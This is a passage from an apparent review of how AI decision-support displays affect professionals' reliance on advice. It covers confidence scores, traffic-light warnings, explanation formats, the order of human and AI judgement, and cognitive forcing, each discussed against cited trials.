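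Both formats helped mainly because people followed right advice more often. Neither made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice overall, partly because the researchers had picked cases so that the figures were misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. In those cases, compared with the bare answer, the odds that people followed the wrong advice were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with the record. Where the figures were rightly low, the odds fell by 39% with the confidence figure and 45% with the record. When the AI was wrong but confident, people with the record followed its advice more often than people who saw no reliability information, so Gurney and colleagues seem too generous in calling the record especially valuable in such cases. People with the record did follow these mistakes less often than people with the confidence figure,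 but that difference was not statistically significant.

Behzad and colleagues computed the record by training a second, simpler model that grouped people by where the AI tended to go wrong. The screen then showed how often the AI was right for the person's group. A hospital could start with groups its doctors already use, such as diagnosis, age band or type of scanner, and a law firm could start with field of law and court. If the vendor of a legal research tool publishes no error rates, the firm can build a record from past questions whose answers it knows. An update to the system can make an existing record useless.

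Small groups of similar cases are the main difficulty. A system that was right in all six similar cases could have a true accuracy as low as 54%. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, deals with this by combining the system's record on similar cases with a prior estimate. A simple version treats an overall accuracy of 90% as if it were ten earlier cases, nine of them right. If the system was right in two of four similar cases, the screen would show 11 out of 14, or 79%, instead of 50%. This keeps a few cases from changing the estimate too much, but it can also hide a weakness in the rare cases that the doctor needs to know about. It seems better to show the count as well, for example "right in 2 of 4 similar cases", so that she can see how little evidence there is.

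### Agreement between models and the traffic-light trial

A hospital can check an LLM's advice by asking several other models the same question, but different models' mistakes are closely related. In the test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If mistakes were unrelated, three models that were each wrong in 10% of cases would all be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weak models in the vote explain some of that gap, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, so using only strong models may not solve the problem.

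Agreement among the models is still some evidence that an answer is right. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians that used ratings from several models as a warning. As in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, participants diagnosed six written cases with optional advice. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and both groups got deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

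According to the trial's registration, three LLMs each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three LLMs was GPT-5.1, which also generated the advice.

Physicians with the benchmark figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the leading diagnosis earned the most points, but alternative diagnoses, evidence and next steps also counted. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that these physicians made 7.6% more correct diagnoses.

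The trial can't show which component helped, because every physician in the second group got both. The light may have directed them to the flawed recommendations, or the benchmark figure may have made them more careful with all six. Separating the effects would take four groups: one with neither component, one with only the benchmark figure, one with only the light, and one with both. Gurney and colleagues' results suggest that the light helped more, but guessing incomes is very different from diagnosing patients.

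The light may also work less well in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than the natural mistakes that models tend to share. The colours also depend on the models' stated confidence, so the light will seldom turn red if all three models are overconfident.

### Unfamiliar cases and training on failures

A simple check, such as whether the patient's age falls within the range of the training data, can be enough to warn users that a case lies outside what the system was trained on. Images require a more elaborate check. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used software for skin lesions that compares each new image with the training images at several stages of the model's processing. If the comparisons are consistent from stage to stage, the image gets a high reliability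 score.

Users can find a reliability score hard to interpret alongside the prediction. In one of their cases, the software gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11. The first number is a strong prediction of cancer, and the second means the image is unlike those the model learned from. A user could easily mistake a melanoma score of 3 for low confidence, when it is a strong prediction that the lesion is harmless. A system can also be wrong about familiar cases, and the invented system makes 63 of its 103 mistakes on common ones.

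Ventura and colleagues also tested whether telling people about the software's limitations in advance helps. They gave 418 lay people in the UK one of five introductions. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate they were.

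Disclosing limitations had small and inconsistent effects. It changed some ratings of individual predictions compared with the introduction without examples, but it made no difference to overall trust once the researchers controlled for people's earlier attitudes. The set of 15 cases people happened to see explained about a third of the variation in how well their ratings of individual predictions matched the software's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. People's ratings also did not become more accurate as they went through the cases.

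This is fairly weak evidence against training professionals on typical failures. The participants made no diagnoses, and they had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right. A more promising format would give doctors or lawyers real past cases with the system's advice, some of it right and some wrong, and show them the correct answer after they decide each case. Designers would still have to test this training, since users might learn to recognise only the mistakes used in it.

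### When a green light ends scrutiny

Suppose the invented system shows a green light on common cases, where its advice is right 93% of the time, and a red light on rare cases, where it is right 60% of the time. The lights are accurate, but common cases are so numerous that 63 mistakes come with a green light and only 40 with a red one. If the doctor relies on her own judgement in the rare cases, she gets 15 more of them right. But if she also stops checking the green cases, where she used to catch 25 of the 63 mistakes, she ends up with ten more mistakes overall than before.

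Experts sometimes follow wrong advice even when they can see how uncertain the system is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the model's uncertainty was low in half of the 30. The sample is tiny, but it includes these low-uncertainty mistakes, where displaying the score is most dangerous because it makes wrong advice look reliable.

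Removing the green light may not help, because users may then treat the absence of a red light as a green one. Setting the threshold by how much harm a mistake would do is probably more useful. If a missed mistake is 100 times as bad as the time lost to a check, and a check catches more than half of the mistakes, then even advice that is right 98% of the time is worth checking. Equally reliable advice might need no check if the worst outcome is an awkward sentence in a letter.

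False red lights also do harm, because they make users spend time on correct advice or reject it, as Fregosi and colleagues' participants did. Users may also dislike seeing uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), scheduling experts felt less confident in their decisions when they saw a forecast's uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly help. But their confidence was unrelated to how well they did, so a drop in confidence is a poor reason to remove the display. Complexity is a better reason to change it, because clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and treat the output as simply right or wrong, as *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns. Showing a single signal, with the record behind it one click away, lowers that risk.

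Once the system is in use, a hospital can have a second reader check a random sample of green cases without seeing the advice. The hospital can then measure how often green advice is wrong and how many of those mistakes users still catch. If users spend less and less time on green cases and catch fewer of the mistakes, they have begun to rely on the light instead of their own judgement.

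## Choosing what an explanation shows

A red light can warn a doctor that the system's advice may be wrong, but she still has to find any error herself. Developers add explanations to help her find it. They may also want explanations to teach her something, help her justify the decision to a patient or a court, or let the person affected contest it.

A design team should first decide what an explanation is for, because one display rarely serves every purpose well. An explanation helps a user catch an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. An explanation meant to teach her has to be true of the disease or the law as well as of the model. One meant to justify a decision has to give reasons that a doctor or judge can put forward as her own. A defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs to know which facts about him affected the score, so that he can dispute the false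 ones.

### What each type can and cannot reveal

**Feature weights** show how much each piece of information moved the system's output. One common method, SHAP, compares the output with and without a piece of information and averages the difference over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose a system puts a typical patient's risk of sepsis at 10%. For one particular patient, it would estimate 30% given only her blood lactate, 20% given only her age, and 50% given both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 25 points. Age adds 10 or 20, so its weight is 15. Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 50%. The weights don't show whether the lactate value is right, or whether lowering it would help the patient.

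Different explanation methods can also produce different weights for the same output. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 intensive care clinicians saw two explanations of the same correct alert. The main factor in one was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the other didn't include that sign. This didn't bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. That is reasonable if they examine the patient anyway, but it suggests they weren't using the explanation to check the alert.

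**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. They can reveal that a model is relying on a label in the corner of an X-ray instead of on the lung, but they can't show how the model interpreted a region. A harmless lump and a cancer can appear in the same place, so the map for a wrong diagnosis may look just like the map for the right one.

**Similar cases** are past cases that the system rates most similar to the current one, shown with their confirmed diagnoses or outcomes. A radiologist can compare the images herself, but if the system's measure of similarity ignores the detail that matters, the examples will all support the same mistake.

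A **counterfactual explanation** shows the smallest change in the input that would lead to different advice. A defendant might learn that his risk score would be medium instead of high if he had not missed one court date. Usually several changes would alter the advice, and some, such as being ten years older, are useless to him. Counterfactual explanations also describe only the model. For example, a drug that improves a laboratory value may lower a patient's risk score without lowering her risk.

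**Cited evidence** links the advice to a guideline, study or court decision that the user can check. A genuine source may not support the advice, and checking whether it does takes extra work.

**Written reasoning**, often called chain-of-thought, is the series of steps an LLM can write out before its answer. A doctor can compare the steps with what she knows, but they may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation represents the model's actual computation. They point out that an explanation produced by a simpler second model can't be completely faithful, because otherwise the simpler model could replace the original. An imperfect explanation may still be useful, but someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

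LLMs that use tools leave a record that is easier to check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that first considered adenosine for a woman with asthma and a racing heartbeat. It then searched the guidelines, found that the drug can be dangerous for people with asthma, and switched to verapamil. A doctor can open the guideline and confirm that step without knowing what happened inside the model.

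**Evidence for and against several options** replaces the recommendation. For each possible diagnosis or legal argument, the system lists what supports it and what counts against it. Miller proposed this approach in 2023 as "evaluative AI", and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes it as a way to make users consider the evidence for themselves. The lists take longer to read than a recommendation, and users may still overlook an option that isn't included.

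### One case, three explanations

Suppose a doctor is prescribing a blood thinner for an 81-year-old woman. Doctors halve the dose of this drug if at least two of these are true: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has poor kidney function. The woman's kidneys are fine, and her record lists her weight as 68 kg, so the software recommends the full dose. But that weight was recorded 14 months ago, and she now weighs 56 kg.

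| Type of explanation | What the screen shows | What the doctor can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Full dose. Kidney function 50%, weight 35%, age 15% | Weight mattered, but nothing suggests that it is wrong |
| What would change the answer | Full dose. Half dose if weight were 60 kg or less (recorded: 68 kg, 14 months ago) | Which figure to check, and how far off it would have to be |
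| Cited evidence | Full dose, with a link to the dosing rule | The rule is genuine, and the advice seems to follow from it |

The second explanation works best here because the mistake is in the patient's data. If the software had applied an outdated rule to the correct weight, the link to the rule would have been more useful. A design team can collect mistakes the system has made and work out which type of explanation would have exposed each one.

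### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute overreliance to a trade-off between effort and gain. As a simple formula, checking is worthwhile if:

Chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose the doctor thinks that 10% of the software's dose recommendations are wrong, that checking would reveal 80% of the mistakes, and that preventing one is worth an hour of her time. A check is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes to her. She will probably skip it if she has to search the record for five minutes, but do it if the explanation puts the patient's weight and its date next to the dose, where she can check them in seconds.

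An explanation can also discourage checking. If 10% of recommendations are wrong but a fluent paragraph convinces a user that only 1% are, a check will seem worth only about half a minute of her time, and she may skip one that takes a minute.

The maze experiments support this account's claims about effort. In one experiment, some participants saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, while others got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up") beside it. On medium and hard mazes, people with the drawn path accepted fewer wrong answers. The written directions worked no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow.

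But these explanations made errors unusually easy to see, because the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong. A wrong diagnosis seldom comes with such an obvious sign, and a clinical explanation that is just as quick to read may reveal much less.

### Do explanations help users catch errors?

In the best-known early experiment with clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 participants diagnose patients from case descriptions with help from AI models, some of them systematically biased. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Afroogh and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations.

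Later results are mixed. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and it doesn't show whether users became better at rejecting wrong advice or just accepted more advice, right or wrong.

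People commonly seem to accept more advice when it comes with an explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, though they didn't help people override wrong advice. Explanations did even less in a study by Cohen and colleagues, in which people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they read the explanation when the AI was wrong, and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

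Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis.

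However, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 94.0% and those who saw only the diagnosis scored 89.6%, but the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped somewhat.

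Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists' answers matched 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning. Without reasoning, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief text with the diagnosis was correct. With the ranked list, it was much higher, at 63.3% or 80.0%. Perhaps a list that justifies every entry gives the impression that someone has already weighed the alternatives. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistakes without the AI, and the formats were not wrong on the same cases.

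Citations can make wrong advice convincing too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers, judged whether the linked sources supported them, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

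| Situation | A source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were usually right to take a supporting source seriously. On questions that three of them rated, the system was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But when an answer that seemed supported was wrong, they had little left to protect them from the error. The influence may also partly run the other way, since someone who already accepts an answer is more likely to see support for it. And because everyone saw the citations, the study can't show how much the citations added to the answers.

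No type of explanation is clearly best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts, while heat maps mainly improved clinicians' impressions. In one study, for example, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile, and some results conflict with it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the current image than with typical examples for comparison.

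Averages can also hide harm to some users. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the mean accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

Experience probably accounts for some of the differences. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which explanations, some of them written by LLMs, made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These results are compatible because beginners have the most to learn from a correct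 explanation but the least knowledge to check a wrong one.

### Effects on trust, confidence and workload

Explanations can make users more confident without making them noticeably more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 clinicians a tool that estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth early. The tool shows how the risk has changed over time and which factors influenced it most, along with a summary written by an LLM. Each clinician assessed five patients with the tool and five with an ordinary summary of the record.

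With the tool, average workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a 100-point scale, and confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight nephrology staff. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but with 40 assessments in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. The three junior staff in this group did worse with the tool, though three people are too few to draw conclusions from.

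Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior clinicians did. One chief physician noticed a digestive disease in the summary that was not in the patient's data. An explanation that puts the claim and the data side by side makes such mistakes easier to catch. Too much data makes them harder to catch, and several clinicians found the chart cluttered. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with the overall trend and the three main factors, and showing the rest on demand.

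More detailed explanations may have added to clinicians' stress in a breast cancer study. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians diagnose ultrasound images in five stages. The clinicians first worked without AI, then saw the system's diagnosis, then the probability of each diagnosis, then the tumour's location, and finally the location with areas of high and low confidence. Mental demand did not change significantly between the stages with AI. Stress was 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when the location first appeared than when clinicians saw only the diagnosis. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue could also have caused the increase.

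The same study is weak evidence about confidence scores. Its abstract states that high scores substantially increased trust, but trust rose by only 0.1 points in the results, which could be chance. A 1.5-point drop in accuracy with high confidence is also reported as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as not significant, which is odd enough to suggest a mix-up in the figures.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes. Each of 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the six: a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a chance to enter their own confidence, questions from the AI, or a chart of past performance. The AI's suggestions led participants to abandon 94 of their 203 right answers when the AI was wrong, and they corrected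 200 of their 481 wrong answers when it was right.

Confidence levels significantly improved accuracy, but the AI's questions and letting people enter their own confidence did not. The paper's statements about whether text or visual explanations helped are contradictory. Text explanations made people rate the system as more reliable but also more complex, and did not increase their trust in it. These results are a poor basis for choosing between the six options, because each group had 18 people and everyone was seeing each question for the third time by the final step.

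Physicians seem to like reasoning they can trace. Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare an LLM that could use tools with the same model without them, and with an older model that gave only answers. Across 315 cases, the physicians preferred the tool-using model's reasoning 84.1% of the time, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, it was usually because the reasoning was circular.

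Even so, the tool-using model was right in only 34.9% of cases, and the physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers above those of the other two models. The paper goes too far in treating this as overreliance, because the physicians had to put one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, and they never made a decision about a patient. The tool-using model was also more accurate than the other version, so they may have preferred its reasoning because it was better rather than because they could see the tools at work.

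### Are patients and litigants owed an explanation?

Patients and litigants may have a claim to an explanation even if it does not improve the professional's accuracy. Some people already have a legal right to one, but there is disagreement about whether explanations are owed on ethical grounds and how much they must cover.

The best argument for showing the reasons behind a system's output is that people can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. Suppose a judge keeps a defendant in jail partly because of a high risk score. If the defendant learns only that the instrument is right 70% of the time, he has nothing to dispute. If he learns that two missed court dates raised his score, he can show that he was in hospital on one of them. A patient deciding whether to consent to surgery also needs to know the reasons for it, because she may weigh them differently from her doctor.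 *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations are especially important in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the tests to confirm a system's output, and that they help doctors and patients decide together.

The opposing view is that patients are mainly owed a decision that is likely to be right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and patients had good reason to take it. If an opaque system misses five cancers in 100 and an explainable one misses eight, choosing the explainable one means that three more patients miss an early diagnosis. The explanation they get might also misstate how the system reached its decision. Afroogh and colleagues therefore want experts to verify systems against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of explaining opaque models after the fact.

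Supporters of explanation can reply that this works only where someone can find out whether decisions were right. A court learns whether the people it releases come back to court, but never whether the people it detained would have. Some grounds for a decision are also unacceptable, however well they predict outcomes. An accuracy figure can't show whether a risk score depends on race, directly or through a substitute such as postcode.

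Those who think reliability is enough can reply that a patient needs to hear her doctor's reasons rather than an explanation of how the model reached its output. The doctor can tell her, without using a heat map, that the scan shows a shadow, that the software is right about nine in ten such shadows, and that a biopsy will settle the question. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* takes a middle position. It would hold AI to the standard of explanation that people expect of human reasoning, and it cites a review that accepts opaque but accurate systems for low-risk screening but requires interpretable justification for high-risk interventions.

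Whether anyone can check the result in another way seems a more useful dividing line than the level of risk. An opaque screening test is easier to defend if a biopsy follows it. A detained defendant has no such check, so he should be told which facts the system used and how they influenced the score, and he should have a real chance to correct them. If the developer can't report the facts and their influence accurately, the court should not use the score. A false explanation could be worse for him than none, because he might spend his hearing disputing a fact that made no difference to the score.

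### Matching the explanation to its purpose

Trials have tested few of these pairings directly, so they are starting points for a team's own tests.

| Purpose | Explanation to try first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catching wrong or outdated data | What would change the answer, with the recorded value and its date | Users miss as many seeded data errors as they do without it |
| Catching a misread image | Similar cases, including some that look alike but had a different diagnosis | Users accept wrong diagnoses more often than with the advice alone |
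| Catching an unsupported claim | The exact passage from the source beside the claim | Users accept claims whose passage is genuine but irrelevant |
| Learning | Evidence for and against several options | Users do no better on new cases without the system |
| Justifying a decision to a patient or court | Cited evidence that the professional can restate as her own reasons | She can't defend the decision without reading from the screen |
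| Contesting a decision | The facts used, their weights and what would change the answer | People correct a false fact, but nobody recalculates the result |

The most important warning sign is that an explanation raises users' trust without helping them catch more errors. Suppose that users with the explanation rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5 and users without it at 3.5, but both groups catch 12 of 40 seeded errors. The explanation has made the system more persuasive but no safer to use. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger the "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the system.

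A team can also test whether users take in the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians saw ten cases with shuffled factors and weights in the explanation and were not told about the change. If doctors accept the advice as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, its content isn't affecting their decisions. The team should then change or remove the explanation, because it takes up space on the screen and may still make wrong advice look well founded.

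## Choosing who judges first and when to slow the user down

A doctor who sees the system's answer before she examines a scan tends to look at the scan, and at any explanation, with that answer in mind. This is anchoring, the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. Designers can affect it by choosing when the advice appears. That choice also determines how often users work out an answer themselves, and so how much practice they get.

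### Four orders of work

| Order | Anchoring | Time | Missed findings | Record of the user's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | On the system's answer | Usually the shortest | She may overlook what the system missed | None |
| User's judgment first | On her own answer | An extra step in every case | Each can catch what the other missed | Complete |
| Advice on request | Depends on when she asks | Short if she seldom asks | The system can't help with a problem she doesn't suspect | Only whether and when she asked |
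| Advice only on disagreement | On her own answer | Extra time only when the two differ | Nothing alerts her to what both missed | Complete |

Two experiments with professionals compare the first two orders. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On findings that experts tend to agree about, those who saw the answers immediately were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

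Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right in 90% of their answers, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. One reason is that they anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. They revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, and they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. The extra step did not measurably slow them down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist needed about a minute and the slowest more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

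The other experiment supports showing the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%. Answers given before consulting it scored 75%. The three-point gap could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored about as well as the best group and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so the advice was mostly good and the trial provides little evidence about which order protects patients from bad advice.

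The same trial showed that an LLM can anchor on its user's answer. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, against 3% when it had not seen a physician's answer. A physician would mistake this overlap for a second opinion confirming hers. To prevent this, developers can have the software generate its answer from the case alone and only then compare it with the user's.

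Users may be too easily reassured when an AI agrees with them, even when the agreement is genuine. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. A user's first judgment may also be a poor anchor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians deciding how to treat complex sepsis cases without AI chose the best option only 47.1% of the time.

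Early advice is particularly useful while the doctor is still gathering information, because it can prompt another question before the patient leaves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who got suggestions during the consultation had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without them.

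Showing advice only on disagreement saves users from reading advice that changes nothing. In the earlier example of a doctor reading 200 scans, the software would interrupt her in the 70 cases where only one of them is right, including 30 where she is right. It would show no advice in the ten cases where both are wrong. Still, fewer interruptions may keep people using the system. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped considering the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was too demanding.

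### One scan and one bail file

Suppose a chest scan shows two small growths, one in the right lung and one behind the heart, and the software marks only the first.

If the radiologist sees the advice at once, she goes straight to the mark, agrees with it and measures the growth. She then checks the rest of the scan more quickly, because the software has marked nothing there, and misses the growth behind the heart. The log records her agreement but not whether she would have found the first growth without the software. Something like this may have happened to the English breast-screening readers who, when they used the AI's prompts, found far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

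If she reads the scan first, she searches both lungs with no marks on the image. She finds the growth behind the heart but mistakes the one in the right lung for a blood vessel. She records her provisional report, opens the advice, looks at the marked spot again and adds the second growth to her report. The record shows who found what, which could also help her in front of a jury. The weak point is the second look, because she has already decided that the spot is a vessel and may only glance at it and keep her answer, as the veterinary radiologists usually did.

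The bail file of the defendant from the earlier example shows two missed court dates, and he was in hospital on one of them. The risk assessment instrument counts both and rates him high risk.

If the score is on the cover sheet, the judge starts reading with a high risk in mind. The missed dates seem to confirm it, and she detains him without reaching the hospital's letter near the end of the file. If she reads the file first, she writes "release, weekly reporting, one absence explained" and then sees the score. The conflict leads her to ask whether the instrument counted the date he missed while in hospital. This order takes a few more minutes, and it helps only if she finds the letter, because otherwise the score will confirm her mistake.

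In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Participants received support from a supposed AI either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

### Making users think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Designers of decision support can choose from several such steps:

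- **Recording an answer first** makes the user examine the case before she knows what the system advises.
- **A delay** gives her time to form a view, but she can spend it reading her email.
- **A required reason** makes her put into words why she accepts or rejects the advice.
- **A prompt to name contrary evidence**, such as "What speaks against pneumonia here?", targets anchoring most directly. It also takes the most effort, and the user has to know enough to answer it.

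Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021, in an experiment with photographs of meals. Their simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately followed it in 64% of cases, while people who had to answer first, wait or click for the advice followed it in 48%. The people who faced one of these steps also picked the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice immediately. But people without any AI were right in 49% of the same cases, so the steps undid less than half of the harm. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, the steps made no difference to accuracy. The experiment could not show which of the three steps worked best.

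There is real but limited evidence that users liked the more effective designs less. People rated designs with forcing steps as more complex than those without (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also said they would be slightly less keen to use them, but that difference could be due to chance. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could also arise because people who trust a system check it less, whatever its design.

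Forcing steps also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

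Results with professionals are mixed. The veterinary radiologists ignored nearly all of the advice that contradicted them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students judged X-rays before seeing a heat map and then the AI's diagnosis. The advice improved accuracy, except when it was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an injury or disease. After each piece of feedback, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to change their answer, which may have made changing it easier. A hospital that makes doctors answer first could add the same question whenever the system's answer differs from theirs.

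Everett and colleagues' trial can't show whether naming contrary evidence helps, because physicians in both groups had to list evidence for and against each diagnosis. Any step that forces users to think more carefully is also limited, because it can't supply knowledge they lack. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do, and that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent results.

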